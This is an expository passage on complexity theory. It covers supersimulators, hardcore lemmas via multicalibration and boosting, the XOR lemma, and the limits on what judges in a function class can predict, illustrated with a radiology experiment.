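- Impossible: for every size s and every target g, some predictor of size s passes all tests of size s¹⁰⁰.
- True: for every target g, there is a size s, below a ceiling that does not depend on g, at which some predictor of size s passes all tests of size s¹⁰⁰.

The extractor and hash function constructions refute the first statement because, for a fixed size, each gives a target on which predictors of that size fail. Refuting the second statement would take a single target on which predictors of every size up to the ceiling fail.

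The hash function rules out a very long range of sizes s, but good predictors exist at sizes on both sides of that range. Let the tolerance be 0.1 on the scale from −1 to 1, and let g be a hash function that has correlation at most 0.1 with every circuit of size at most n³⁰⁰ but can be computed by a circuit of size a little over n³⁰¹. If s is at most n³, the tests have size at most n³⁰⁰, so the constant prediction 0 passes them all. If s is between about n^3.1 and n³⁰⁰, g is small enough to be one of the tests, and every predictor of size s fails it. Once s is large enough for a circuit that computes g, the predictor h = g passes every test.

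Dividing the domain into parts and using a different hash function on each, built against widely separated sizes, can rule out only a few more sizes. Suppose a part makes up a fraction w of the domain, and a test outputs 1 if the input lies in this part and the outcome equals the value of the part's hash function. The test outputs 1 with probability w on real outcomes, and with probability about w/2 on outcomes from a predictor too small to compute anything correlated with the hash function. The difference exceeds 0.1 only if w is greater than 0.2, so at most four parts can cause a failure. The limit on the number of bad sizes shows that no other construction can do much better. Each failure requires a noticeable part of g to become predictable at the next size, which can happen only a limited number of times.

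The bound of Chen and colleagues does not rule out supersimulators either. The black-box argument makes the predictor large by counting the full size of the tests for each call. A supersimulator may still make about 1/ε² calls, but it calls only tests that fit inside its own circuit. It never runs the tests of size s¹⁰⁰, because the process stops at a size where none of them would help.

### What an exponent of 10³⁰⁰ means

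For k = 100 and ε = 1/10, Dwork and Tankala give n^(10³⁰⁰) as an illustrative upper bound on s. The squared-error proof gives a much smaller exponent, about 10⁶⁶, as the table shows. The main proof in their 2026 paper clips only once, as Trevisan and colleagues did, because the application to property testing needs a predictor of that form. That proof allows up to 2/ε² rounds, or 200 here, and would by itself give an exponent of about 10⁴⁰⁰.

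The bound is still a polynomial with a fixed exponent, which matters for statements about all input lengths at once. Even if no polynomial-size circuit comes close to computing g, the theorem provides a polynomial-size predictor that passes tests as large as the hundredth power of the predictor's size. The exponent stays below the ceiling for every g, although the row of the table that gives the good size may change with n.

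The theorem gives no new information for any input length that could occur in practice. The trivial predictor h = g passes every test, and every function on n bits has a circuit of size at most about 2^n/n. The ceiling n^(10³⁰⁰) is larger than 2^n until n reaches about 10³⁰³, and the observable universe has only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Even with the exponent 10⁶⁶, n would have to exceed 10⁶⁸ before the ceiling fell below 2^n.

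Supersimulators can be much smaller than this ceiling, which assumes that the process fails 33 times and that every failed test is as large as the rules allow. For the hash function built against n³⁰⁰, the process stops immediately with a constant predictor. If a few small tests detect everything that larger tests can, the predictor stays small too. But the theorem does not identify the good size for a given target. Confirming that the process may stop requires showing that no test of size s¹⁰⁰ succeeds, and the proof provides no efficient way to do this.

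The dependence on ε is a more serious limitation. At ε = 0.01, there can be 3,333 failures, and the exponent rises to about 10⁶⁶⁶⁶. If ε shrinks like 1/n, as cryptographic applications often require, the size bound exceeds 2^n at every input length and the theorem becomes trivial, while the ordinary bound s/ε² remains polynomial. Supersimulators are therefore useful mainly when ε is constant.

The power k also has to be fixed in advance, or replaced by another rule for how fast the tests grow. With tests of size s^(log s), which is close to what Trevisan and colleagues originally wanted, each round squares the logarithm of the size. After 33 rounds the logarithm can reach (log n)^(2³³), where 2³³ is about 8.6 billion. This is still far smaller than n for very large n, but the predictor's size is no longer polynomial.

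### What follows from passing larger tests

A test slightly larger than the predictor can compute h(x) and then select only the inputs with a particular prediction. On the 1,000 inputs, the predictor that reversed the truth on group A passed every test that depends only on the group. But the test "is h(x) equal to 1?" selects the 250 inputs whose prediction is 1 and whose outcome is 0, so it has a gap of −0.25. Computing this test takes only one more comparison than computing h.

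A predictor that passes all tests somewhat larger than itself is nearly calibrated once its predictions are rounded to multiples of ε. If the tests are also large enough to make one more call to a function in F, the rounded predictor is multicalibrated for F, with a tolerance that is a power of ε. No separate recalibration step is needed.

Dwork and Tankala also give a version in which the tolerance shrinks as the predictor grows. It produces two predictors, h of size s and a larger one, h′. The larger predictor passes all tests of size G(s) with tolerance ε(s), where G may grow and ε may shrink as quickly as we like. The average of (h − h′)² is at most about α, a small constant chosen in advance. We can then write

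g = h + (h′ − h) + (g − h′),

which has the same form as the three-part decomposition behind Szemerédi's lemma, with h′ − h as the small error term.

To prove this, we apply the calibrated form of the regularity lemma repeatedly, each time with tests much larger than the previous predictor. The squared error is always between 0 and 1, so it falls by at most α in at least one of the first 1/α steps. Let h and h′ be the predictors before and after this step. Expanding the squares shows that E[(h − h′)²] equals the fall in squared error plus 2·E[(h − h′)·(g − h′)]. The second term is small because h is one of the tests that h′ passes and h′ is calibrated.

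So h itself passes the tests of size G(s) with a tolerance of about √α. The 2025 preprint had the cube root of α instead. Ignoring constants, reaching a tolerance of 0.1 now takes 100 steps, compared with 1,000 under the earlier estimate.

The main addition in the 2026 paper is about property testing. A tester receives m random inputs and the value of an unknown function f on each, and has to decide whether f has some property or differs from every function with that property on more than a given fraction of inputs. One such property is that f equals 1 on at least 60% of inputs. Eric Blais and Yuichi Yoshida showed in 2019 that a constant number of samples is enough exactly when the property roughly depends only on the averages of f over a bounded number of fixed parts of the domain, though these parts could be extremely hard to compute.

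Dwork and Tankala prove that if the tester is a circuit of size s, then a circuit of size 2^(O(m))·s can determine which part an input belongs to. They also prove a converse, that properties with such easily computed parts have efficient testers. The proof replaces the tester with a simpler stand-in, which must pass tests that come from labelling functions slightly larger than the stand-in. It uses a supersimulator because the ordinary regularity lemma cannot provide such a stand-in.

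## Finding the inputs on which the tests can only guess

When a target g is δ-hard for a class, the functions in the class may fail on different inputs. One circuit may err on one hundredth of the domain and another on a different hundredth, so that for every input some circuit is correct. Impagliazzo's hardcore lemma shows that there is still a fixed set, making up a sizeable share of the domain, on which no function in the class does noticeably better than a coin flip.

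Let F be a class of 0/1-valued functions, and let F′ be the larger class of functions whose complexity relative to F is at most a certain polynomial in 1/ε and 1/δ. If g is δ-hard for F′, then there is a set H, called a hardcore set for F, that contains at least a fraction 2δ of the domain and on which every f in F agrees with g with probability at most 1/2 + ε. Impagliazzo's original proof gave density δ, and Thomas Holenstein improved it to 2δ in 2005.

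In the example with 1,000 inputs, combining functions of the group only gives more functions of the group, so F′ is the same as F and δ is still 0.3. A hardcore set of 600 inputs consists of all 500 inputs in A, the 50 inputs in B with outcome 0, and any 50 inputs in B with outcome 1. In this set, half of the outcomes in each group are 1, so every function of the group is right on exactly 300 of the 600 inputs.

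No larger set would work, because the function that outputs 1 everywhere makes only 300 errors in total and can therefore be wrong on half of a set only if the set has at most 600 members. In general, if some function in F errs on only a fraction δ of the domain, a hardcore set cannot have density much above 2δ, which is why Holenstein's bound is the best possible.

Most proofs produce a measure instead of a set. A measure μ gives each input a weight between 0 and 1, and its density E[μ] is the average weight. This agrees with the earlier definition, because drawing inputs in proportion to their weights makes no input more than 1/E[μ] times as likely as before. A set is a measure whose weights are all 0 or 1. In the example, one could give weight 1 to all of A and to the 50 inputs in B with outcome 0, and weight 1/9 to each of the other 450 inputs in B. Those 450 have a total weight of 50,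 so the density is still 0.6, and functions of the group are still right half of the time.

We can turn a measure into a set by including each input at random with probability equal to its weight. With the weights above, this keeps about 50 of the 450 inputs. If the domain is large compared with the logarithm of the number of functions in F, the random fluctuations are too small to help any of those functions guess better.

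### Weighting each input by the predictor's error

The regularity lemma provides a hardcore measure almost directly. Trevisan and colleagues apply it with tolerance εδ to get a simple predictor h with the same average as g, then give each input x the weight μ(x) = |g(x) − h(x)|.

The density of this measure, E[μ], is at least δ. If we choose a cutoff t uniformly at random between 0 and 1 and guess 1 wherever h(x) is at least t, the guess at x is wrong with probability |g(x) − h(x)|. The average error over all cutoffs is therefore E[μ], so some cutoff gives a function with error at most E[μ]. This function is barely more complex than h, so it belongs to F′, and its error is at least δ because g is δ-hard for F′.

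To show that the measure is hardcore, let [f = g] be 1 where f is right and 0 where it is wrong. Then at every input

|g − h| · [f = g] = (f − ½)·(g − h) + ½·|g − h|,

as one can check for each of the four combinations of values of f and g. Now take averages. Since g and h have the same average, the ½ in the first bracket contributes nothing, and what remains of that term is E[f·(g − h)], which is at most εδ. Dividing by the density, which is at least δ, shows that f is right with probability at most 1/2 + ε.

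The reason is easiest to see if h also takes only the values 0 and 1. The measure then picks out the inputs where h is wrong. Half of these have outcome 1 and prediction 0, and the other half have outcome 0 and prediction 1. A test f that cannot distinguish g from h equals 1 about equally often on both halves. Since f is right on the first half when it equals 1 and on the second when it equals 0, it is right about half of the time overall.

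On the 1,000 inputs, with predictions of 0.5 on A and 0.9 on B, every input in A gets weight 0.5. In B, the 50 inputs with outcome 0 get weight 0.9 and the other 450 get weight 0.1. The total is 250 + 45 + 45 = 340, so the density is 0.34, a little above δ = 0.3 and far below the optimal 0.6. Most of the shortfall comes from A, where no function can do better than guess and every input could have weight 1. Scaling up all the weights by the same factor hardly helps, since the weights of 0.9 can only grow to 1, which raises the density to 0.38.

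The earlier predictor that replaced 0.5 with a coin flip on A doesn't allow even that. It is wrong on 250 inputs in A, which get weight 1, and the other 250 get weight 0. The density is again 0.34. Casacuberta, Gopalan and colleagues note that these weights can have density barely above δ. They also show that if h is calibrated, the density is E[2h(1 − h)]. On a piece with prediction v, this is 2v(1 − v), whereas the largest possible density is twice the smaller of v and 1 − v. The two are nearly equal when v is close to 0 or 1, and they differ by a factor of two when v is 1/2.

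### A hardcore set in every piece

Casacuberta, Dwork and Vadhan get the full density by starting from a multicalibrated partition, without assuming that g is hard. For every g with values 0 and 1, there is a partition of low complexity in which each piece P above a minimum size contains a hardcore set H_P. H_P makes up at least a fraction 2b_P of P, where b_P is the balance of g on P, and every f in F is right on at most a fraction 1/2 + ε/b_P of H_P. This follows from the earlier lemma about pieces on which g looks constant, which gives a measure of density 2b_P on each piece.

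In the example, the pieces are A and B. The balance of A is 0.5, so its hardcore set is all of A. The balance of B is 0.1, so its hardcore set contains a fifth of B.

The theorem is true but trivial for easy functions. Suppose g belongs to F. On a piece where g averages v, the test g has a gap of v(1 − v), which must be at most ε, so the balance b_P is at most 2ε. The bound 1/2 + ε/b_P is then at least 1, so every function satisfies it.

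To recover the original lemma, we assume again that g is δ-hard for F′. The function that finds which piece P an input is in and guesses the majority outcome on P errs on a fraction b_P of P. This function belongs to F′ because the partition has low complexity, so the average of b_P, weighted by the sizes of the pieces, is at least δ. The union of the sets H_P therefore has density at least 2δ, apart from the tiny pieces that the theorem doesn't cover.

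The union is also hardcore. A piece with a share w of the domain contributes a set with a share 2b_P·w, on which f beats a coin flip by at most ε/b_P. The balance b_P cancels when we multiply these, leaving 2εw. Summing over the pieces gives at most 2ε, and dividing by the union's density, which is at least 2δ, gives an overall advantage of at most ε/δ. A partition with tolerance εδ therefore gives an advantage of at most ε.

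For measures, the pieces have to be combined in the right proportions. In the example, suppose we pick A or B with probability 1/2 each and then pick a random member of its hardcore set. Each chosen input in B would be five times as likely as before, so the density would be only 0.2. Picking A with probability 5/6 and B with probability 1/6 gives all 600 inputs equal probability. Casacuberta, Gopalan and colleagues found a gap in the original argument for gluing measures and repaired it in their own proof.

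Reingold, Trevisan and colleagues had already proved a version of the lemma with partitions in 2008. Their partition had complexity exponential in 1/ε. They also assumed that g is hard, but Casacuberta, Dwork and Vadhan point out that a small change to the proof removes this assumption. Dwork, Lee and colleagues used multicalibration to prove a hardcore lemma for targets that take values between 0 and 1.

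### Full density without multicalibration

The hardcore lemma is only useful if F′ is not much larger than F. If F consists of circuits of size s and the proof combines q of them, g has to be hard for circuits of size about q·s. Casacuberta, Dwork and Vadhan gave q as about 1/(ε²δ²), the same as for the weights |g − h|. Casacuberta, Gopalan and colleagues corrected this to about 1/(ε¹²δ⁶) for the proof that goes through multicalibration, partly because of the extra calls to a learner. At ε = δ = 0.1, ignoring constants, that is 10¹⁸ functions instead of 10,000.

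They also give a way to keep the density of 2δ at the lower cost. Their measure is

μ(x) = |g(x) − h(x)| / max(h(x), 1 − h(x)).

In the example, the denominator is 0.5 on A and 0.9 on B. The weight is therefore 1 on A and on the 50 inputs in B with outcome 0, and 1/9 on the other 450 inputs in B. These weights form the measure of density 0.6 described at the start of the section.

Calculating the density requires only calibration over the whole domain. In a piece with prediction v below 1/2, a fraction v of the inputs have outcome 1 and get weight 1, while the remaining 1 − v have outcome 0 and get weight v/(1 − v). Each group contributes v, so the piece has density 2v. For v above 1/2, the outcomes swap roles and the density is 2(1 − v). Overall, the density is twice the average of min(h, 1 − h). That average is also the error rate of the function that rounds h to 0 or 1. This function belongs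 to F′, so its error rate is at least δ and the density is at least 2δ.

The hardcore property requires weighted multiaccuracy, which means that every f in F satisfies

|E[f · w(h) · (g − h)]| ≤ τ, where w(h) = 1/max(h, 1 − h).

The weight w(h) lies between 1 and 2 and is largest for predictions near 1/2. Multiplying the earlier identity for |g − h| by w(h) gives the corresponding identity for the new measure, and the rest of the proof is unchanged. The tolerance τ must be about ε times the density of the measure.

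Ordinary multiaccuracy would not be enough here, even together with calibration. The earlier predictor with the values 0.95 and 0.45 has both properties, and the new measure built from it has density 0.5. But under this measure, guessing 1 on A and 0 on B is right 53.4% of the time. The errors on A cancel when every input counts equally, but not when the weights are 1.05 for one prediction and 1.82 for the other. The test for A then has a weighted gap of 0.017.

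Multicalibration implies weighted multiaccuracy for every choice of w, because it controls each piece separately. The measure above needs weighted multiaccuracy for only one fixed w, which a correction procedure like the one for ordinary multiaccuracy achieves about as efficiently. Pranay Tankala independently observed that conditions weaker than multicalibration give density 2δ. However, this method yields a single measure for the whole domain. Casacuberta, Gopalan and colleagues think that a hardcore set in every piece requires full multicalibration.

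### Boosting and hardcore sets

Impagliazzo's proof, like the other classical proofs, works by contradiction. If there were no hardcore measure of density δ, then under every measure of at least that density, some function in F would beat a coin flip by more than ε. We could use these functions to build an accurate one.

1. Give every input weight 1.
2. Find a function in F that beats a coin flip under the current weights, and add it to a collection whose majority vote will be the final guess.
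3. Lower the weight of inputs that the vote gets right by a clear margin. Keep weight 1 wherever the vote is wrong.
4. If the average weight is still at least δ, go back to step 2. Otherwise stop.

Every input on which the vote is wrong has weight 1, so when the procedure stops, the vote errs on less than a fraction δ of the inputs. Since the vote belongs to F′, this contradicts the hardness of g.

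Adam Klivans and Rocco Servedio recognised this as boosting in 2003, and showed that any known boosting algorithm gives a proof of the lemma. The hardcore measure has to cover a substantial part of the domain, so the version needed here is smooth boosting, which never puts too much weight on a few inputs.

The tightest bound on the number of functions comes from this line of work. In the version of the lemma in *Universal Hardness From Masking Channels* (Gopalan, Prabhakaran and Tankala, 2026), either there is a hardcore measure of density at least 2δ, or some average of O(log(1/δ)/ε²) functions from F, cut off at a suitable threshold, is correct on at least a fraction 1 − δ of the inputs. The table omits constants.

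| Method | Density | Functions combined | At ε = δ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiaccuracy, weighting by error | δ | 1/(ε²δ²) | 10,000 |
| Multicalibration, gluing the pieces | 2δ | 1/(ε¹²δ⁶) | 10¹⁸ |
| Calibration and weighted multiaccuracy | 2δ | 1/(ε²δ²) | 10,000 |
| Thresholded average | 2δ | log(1/δ)/ε² | 230 |

The methods that start from a predictor use more functions than the thresholded average does, but they give an explicit formula for the measure. Multicalibration also gives a hardcore set in every piece.

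The weights |g − h| also appear when data arrive one at a time with no fixed distribution. In *Defensive Boosting for Online Probabilistic Forecasting*, Noarov and Roth (2026) study a forecaster who announces a probability p for each outcome Y before seeing it. Their algorithm keeps the forecasts multiaccurate for a class of simple rules. If its errors |Y − p| stay large on average, weighting the past rounds by these errors gives a hardcore measure, under which no rule in the class does much better than a coin flip.

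The reverse direction guarantees accuracy. Suppose that under every weighting of the rounds with average weight at least 0.01, some simple rule is right at least 55% of the time. Then no such hardcore measure exists, and after 10,000 rounds the forecaster's average error is at most about 0.01, ignoring constants and logarithms. The algorithm maintains only one learner for the simple rules. The earlier boosting methods in the experiments maintained 100 each and took 20 to 66 times as long per round.

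### The loss in circuit size

For a fixed δ such as 0.01, the best proofs combine about 1/ε² functions. If g is mildly hard for circuits of size s, they therefore show that g is extremely hard on H only for circuits of size about ε²s, which is 10,000 times smaller than s when ε = 0.01. Luca Trevisan asked in 2010 whether this loss is inherent in the lemma itself. Chi-Jen Lu, Shi-Chun Tsai and Hsin-Lung Wu showed in 2011 that a certain restricted kind of proof must lose this factor, but another kind of proof might have avoided it.

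Blanc, Hayderi and colleagues (2024), in *The sample complexity of smooth boosting*, prove that it is. For every ε and every sufficiently large s, there is a function such that

- every circuit of size s gets it wrong on at least 1% of inputs, and
- for every set H of constant density, some circuit of size O(ε²s) is right on a fraction 1/2 + ε of H.

The proof first replaces circuit size by the number of input bits that a function reads. The hard function is the majority of k bits, each 1 or −1. A function that reads only half of the bits agrees with the majority on less than 80% of inputs. But on any set of constant density, some single bit predicts the majority better than a coin flip, by about 1/√k. On a given input, the correlation between a bit and the majority, averaged over the k bits, is the absolute value of the bits' sum divided by k. That absolute value is at least of order √k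 on all but a small fraction of inputs, so every set of constant density contains inputs with a clear majority.

With 63 bits, for instance, the sum lies between −5 and 5 on 55% of inputs. The vote is closest on these inputs, yet some bit still agrees with the majority about 52.3% of the time. Any other set with at least 55% of the inputs has a larger average margin, so some bit agrees with the majority at least as often on it.

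To move from bits to circuits, Blanc and colleagues replace the i-th bit by f_i(x_i), where x_i is a separate block of n bits and f_i is a very complex function. A circuit of size about 2ⁿ/n can compute any one of these functions, which is enough to predict the majority about 1/√k better than a coin flip on any set of constant density. Approximating the majority well takes a circuit about k times as large. With k = 1/ε², this factor matches the loss in circuit size in the hardcore lemma.

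The last step is difficult to prove because a circuit might compute all k functions approximately instead of some of them exactly. The functions f_i also have to be different, because a theorem by Dietmar Uhlig shows that a circuit can evaluate the same function on k separate inputs with almost no increase in size. The proof shows that suitable functions exist by counting circuits, so it does not give an explicit example.

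The same paper proves a related result about learning from samples. Suppose a learner can use m samples to beat a coin flip by ε under every smooth distribution. Turning this into 99% accuracy under the uniform distribution can require about m/ε² samples, even with unlimited computing time. If the learner succeeds under every distribution, including very uneven ones, m/ε samples are always enough. At ε = 0.01, these counts are 10,000m and 100m.

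### Adding noise instead of reweighting

A hardcore measure changes how often each input occurs, whereas Gopalan and colleagues keep the input distribution fixed and change the outcomes with a masking channel. The channel flips the outcome of input x with a probability that depends on x. They choose these probabilities so that no function in F can distinguish the resulting outcomes from fair coin flips.

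A hardcore measure μ gives such a channel if we flip the outcome at x with probability (1 − μ(x))/2. Inputs with weight 1 keep their outcomes, and inputs with weight 0 get random outcomes. With the measure of density 0.6 on the 1,000 inputs, the outcomes stay the same in A and on the 50 inputs in B with outcome 0. The outcome at each of the other 450 inputs in B flips with probability 4/9, so about 200 of them change from 1 to 0. Each group then has about 250 0s and 250 1s.

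This channel flips 20% of all outcomes, so g is hard. Any function in F is wrong on half of the noisy outcomes. The flips can change its error rate by at most 0.2, so it is wrong on at least 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 of the true outcomes. In general, if such a channel flips a fraction 1/2 − δ of outcomes, then g is δ-hard, up to a small error.

Gopalan and colleagues prove that the largest density of a hardcore measure equals the smallest value of a penalised hinge loss, a quantity from machine learning. Let c be a weighted sum of functions from F, with outcomes y coded as 1 and −1. The hinge loss of c at an input is the larger of 0 and 1 − c·y. The quantity to minimise is the average hinge loss plus ε times the sum of the absolute values of the weights. The equality is an instance of convex duality, which pairs a minimisation problem with a maximisation problem that has the same optimal value.

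In the example, with ε = 0, the best choice is c = 0 on A and c = 1 on B. The loss is 1 on every input in A. On B it is 0 for 450 inputs and 2 for the other 50, so it averages 0.2 there. The average over all inputs is 0.6, which is the optimal density.

The duality also explains why an error rate of δ gives a hardcore measure of density 2δ. If c lies between −1 and 1, we choose a cutoff uniformly at random from that range and guess 1 where c is above it and −1 elsewhere. The guess is wrong with probability (1 − c·y)/2, which is half the hinge loss. Clipping c to this range never increases the loss, so for any c, some cutoff gives an error rate of at most half the average hinge loss. If every such guess errs on at least a fraction δ of inputs, the average hinge loss is at least 2δ, and so is the density of the best hardcore measure. In the example, the error rate is 0.3 and the hinge loss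 is 0.6.

Channels become more useful when there are more than two possible outcomes. Suppose there are three. At every input, outcomes 1 and 2 are equally likely and outcome 3 never occurs. Reweighting the inputs cannot make all three equally likely, but a channel can, by keeping each outcome with probability 2/3 and changing it to 3 otherwise.

For outcomes of this kind, there are several reasonable ways to measure how well a function predicts and how much noise a channel adds. Gopalan and colleagues prove that if the two measures match in the sense of convex duality, the best achievable loss equals the fidelity of the best masking channel, meaning how much of the original outcome the channel preserves. Different choices of measures give different hardcore lemmas. As a counterpart to omniprediction, they also use multicalibration to build a single channel that is nearly optimal for many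 measures at once.

### Combining many copies of a hard function

Impagliazzo introduced hardcore sets to give a new proof of Yao's XOR lemma. The XOR of several bits is 1 if an odd number of them are 1. The lemma shows that if g is mildly hard, then the XOR of g(x₁), …, g(x_k) for k independent inputs is very hard to guess.

If g has a hardcore set of density 2δ and at least one of the k inputs falls into it, the value of g on that input looks like a fair coin flip, and so does the XOR of all k values. A guess can be better than random only when all k inputs miss the set, which happens with probability (1 − 2δ)^k. In the example, where 2δ = 0.6, this is 0.4^k, or about 0.0001 for ten inputs.

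Trevisan and colleagues derive the XOR lemma from the regularity lemma without using a hardcore set. On the scale from −1 to 1, the XOR becomes the product g(x₁)·…·g(x_k). Let h be a predictor that passes the tests with tolerance εδ, and split g as before into (g − h)/2 and (g + h)/2. No test in F correlates with the first part by more than εδ. The cutoff argument gives E[|g − h|] ≥ 2δ on this scale, so the average of |g + h|/2 is at most 1 − δ.

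The proof now replaces the factors g(x_i) one at a time by (g(x_i) + h(x_i))/2. The i-th replacement leaves an error term that contains (g(x_i) − h(x_i))/2. If we fix all the inputs except x_i, a test on k inputs becomes a test in F on a single input, so it can detect at most εδ of this term. The i − 1 factors that have already been replaced shrink the term further, to at most εδ·(1 − δ)^(i−1). All the error terms together add up to at most ε. The product that remains at the end has average absolute value at most (1 − δ)^k, so the total correlation of any such test with the XOR is at most

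(1 − δ)^k + ε.

With δ = 0.3 and ten inputs, the first term is about 0.028, compared with 0.0001 from the hardcore set of density 2δ. The bound is weaker for the same reason that the weights |g − h| have lower density.

Using more copies shrinks only the first term. Reducing ε requires assuming that g is hard for larger circuits, so the lemma shows only that the XOR is harder to guess for circuits smaller than those g is hard for. Impagliazzo asked in 1995 why this trade-off appears in every proof of the lemma, since one would expect the XOR of many copies to be hard for circuits of the original size. Blanc and colleagues settled the corresponding question for the hardcore lemma, but their construction has no direct consequence for the XOR lemma, and whether the loss in circuit size is necessary there remains open.

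## What a limited judge's verdicts are worth on those inputs

Suppose a judge gives a verdict, 1 or 0, on the outcome of each input. The judge may be a person or a program, as long as the verdicts are given by some function f in F. If the judge randomizes, f(x) is the probability of the verdict 1. The results about pieces and hardcore sets limit how often such a judge can be right.

On a piece with balance b that satisfies the multicalibration condition, a judge f in F agrees with the truth on at most a fraction 1 − b + 2ε of the piece, so it beats always giving the more common outcome by at most 2ε. On a hardcore set the limit is 1/2 + ε. If F also contains the reversed judge 1 − f, then f agrees with the truth on at least 1/2 − ε of the hardcore set, so reversing its verdicts also gives at most 1/2 + ε agreement.

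Someone who hears the verdict learns just as little about the outcome. Suppose a fraction v of the outcomes on a piece are 1, and the judge outputs 1 on a fraction m of the piece's inputs. If the verdict is 1, someone who knows which piece the input is in should put the chance of outcome 1 at v + E[f·(g − v)]/m. If ε = 0.01 and the judge outputs 1 half of the time, this chance differs from v by at most 2 percentage points.

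### A recognisable region and a hidden one

The table gives the limits for the 1,000 inputs when the verdict depends only on the group, so ε = 0. The hardcore set of B consists of its 50 inputs with outcome 0 and any 50 of its inputs with outcome 1.

| Region | Inputs | Outcome 1 | Best possible agreement | Can the judge recognise it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 500 | 250 | 50% | yes |
| Group B | 500 | 450 | 90% | yes |
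| Hardcore set of B | 100 | 50 | 50% | no |
| Rest of B | 400 | 400 | 100% | no |

Anyone who reads the file can see that an applicant belongs to A, so everybody can know that the judge's verdicts carry no information there and act on it, for instance by abstaining. In general, finding which piece an input belongs to takes more computation than a single judge in F has, because it requires calls to many tests. Somebody who can make those calls, and who has enough past outcomes to estimate v on each piece, can still find out where every judge in F is uninformative.

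The hardcore set of B is different because its definition uses the true outcomes. Suppose F contained a test that equals 1 on exactly the 100 inputs in that set. On those inputs g averages 0.5 instead of 0.9, and they make up a fifth of B, so the test would have a gap of 0.2 · 0.4 = 0.08 on B. B would then violate the multicalibration condition at any tolerance below 0.08. For a piece with balance b, the gap is b(1 − 2b). This is zero when b is 1/2, which is why the judge can recognise A, whose hardcore set is the whole group.

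The judge can be right on 90% of B by always saying 1 without reading the file. All 50 mistakes fall in the hardcore set, but the judge cannot tell which applicants are in it. The 50 inputs with outcome 1 chosen for that set are no harder to judge than the other 400 with outcome 1.

A hidden region can cause harm when somebody else chooses the cases. Suppose a broker knows which members of B will repay and forwards only the 100 applicants in a hardcore set. A lender who approves everyone in B is now right in 50% of cases instead of 90%. The lender can't see the problem in the files, because the tests in F cannot separate the applicants who will repay from those who won't.

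### Stronger judges, panels and single cases

None of these limits applies to a judge even slightly outside F. In the earlier example of merging pieces, F gained a test that picks out 100 inputs in B, including all 50 with outcome 0. Those inputs are a hardcore set of B, so a judge with the new test can recognise the set and abstain on it. The judge's best accuracy on B is still 90%, but if the loss is 1 for a mistake and 0.3 for abstaining, as before, abstaining on the hardcore set reduces the average loss on B from 0.1 to 0.06.

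Accuracy can also jump as circuit size increases. For the hash functions discussed earlier, circuits up to some size S are correct on at most about 55% of inputs, but a circuit roughly n times larger computes the functions exactly.

Several judges together may also know far more than any one of them. Suppose each input carries two independent random bits, the outcome is 1 when the bits differ, and two judges each report a different bit. Either judge alone is right half of the time, while someone who hears both and knows the rule is always right.

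An ordinary vote can do the same. In the earlier example, where the truth is the majority of 63 random bits, a judge who reports one bit is right about 55% of the time, but the majority vote of 63 judges who each report a different bit is always right. The whole domain is a hardcore set for single judges, with ε just above 0.05, but this does not limit the panel's accuracy.

The function in the last example is hard for single judges but easy for panels, so hardness for single judges does not imply hardness for panels. The hardcore lemma therefore has to assume hardness against a larger class than the one in its conclusion. In the version Gopalan and colleagues use, the larger class consists of panels that apply a cutoff to the average of about log(1/δ)/ε² verdicts.

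To make the limit apply to panels of 63 judges as well, we can put every such panel into F. The assumption then has to cover panels of panels, which for ε = δ = 0.1, ignoring constants, means votes among about 230 · 63, or 14,500, judges.

Multicalibration doesn't need the hardness assumption, but there too the tests have to include panels, and this can change the pieces. In the example with 63 bits, a partition that passes the majority-vote test has to approximately separate the inputs with outcome 1 from those with outcome 0. The balance b is then close to zero, so the bound 1 − b + 2ε doesn't limit any judge.

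The limits also apply to averages and allow exceptions. At ε = 0.01, a function that equals 1 on only ten inputs in A, all with outcome 1, has a gap of exactly 0.01 on A and so does not violate the condition. A judge who uses this function is always right when the verdict is 1. In the formula for the listener, m is then 0.02, so a verdict of 1 can raise the chance of outcome 1 from 0.5 to 1. The limits do not restrict accuracy on a single input, because either the judge who always says 1 or the judge who always says 0 is right about it.

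### Experts who use something outside the class

If a judge knows more about a case than the input x records, the judge's verdict is not a function of x, so it is not in F however large F is. *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (Alur, Raghavan and Shah, 2024) uses this to test whether human experts add anything to a class of models. It takes a piece on which no model in F has a covariance of more than ε with the outcome (the multicalibration condition) and measures the covariance between the expert's verdict and the outcome. If that covariance is large enough, no two-valued function in F can account for what the expert knows.

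They put the threshold at √(ε/2), or about 0.07 at ε = 0.01, but it can be lowered to ε. Suppose some f in F accounts for the expert's verdict, meaning that the verdict gives no further information about the outcome once f(x) is known. The expert's covariance with the outcome then equals f's, multiplied by the difference between how often the expert says 1 when f is 1 and when f is 0. That difference is at most 1 and f's covariance is at most ε, so a covariance above ε is enough to rule out every such f. On a balanced piece with ε = 0.01, the expert must be right more than 52% of the time, and 52% is the most a judge in F can achieve.

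What a positive result means depends on F. If F is a short list of models, the expert may simply have a better rule for using the same data. If F contains everything a person could compute from the recorded data, the expert must know something that isn't in the data.

The main experiment used chest X-rays, and F was a short list of eight models from the leaderboard of a public competition that provided 224,316 X-rays as training data. Eight radiologists had assessed a separate set of 500 X-rays. The majority view of five of them served as the truth, and the other three were the experts. Overall, the three experts did about as well as the models at detecting atelectasis, a partial or complete collapse of the lung.

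All eight models judged the condition present on 148 of the 500 X-rays, so none of them can separate these X-rays from one another. Anyone who runs the models can identify this subset. The last column of the table follows from the reported percentages, which fit 106 X-rays with the condition and 42 without.

| Judge | Right when condition present | Right when condition absent | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
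| Each of the eight models | 100% | 0% | 106 of 148 |
| Radiologist 1 | 84.0% | 42.9% | 107 of 148 |
| Radiologist 2 | 72.6% | 47.6% | 97 of 148 |
| Radiologist 3 | 93.4% | 19.0% | 107 of 148 |

The radiologists' verdicts carry information here, unlike the models'. But the subset resembles group B more than group A. Always answering "present" is right 71.6% of the time, and no radiologist beats that by more than one X-ray. When radiologist 1 says "absent", the chance that the condition is present falls from 72% to 49%. That helps someone who wants to avoid false alarms but makes almost no difference to the number of mistakes.

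The average squared error shows the same thing. Treating the models' verdict as a prediction of 1 gives an error of 0.284. Predicting the subset's average, 0.716, lowers the error to 0.203 without using a radiologist's verdict, and adding radiologist 1's verdict lowers it further to 0.187.

The radiologists saw only the X-ray, as the models did, so their advantage comes from a rule that none of the eight models uses. Some of it may also arise because five radiologists set the standard for correct answers, so habits that radiologists share count as correct. The results were similar for fluid around the lung and for consolidation (air spaces filled with fluid or other material), but the samples for two other conditions were too small to support a conclusion. The 2024 experiment tested only these eight models, so it gives no evidence about newer ones.

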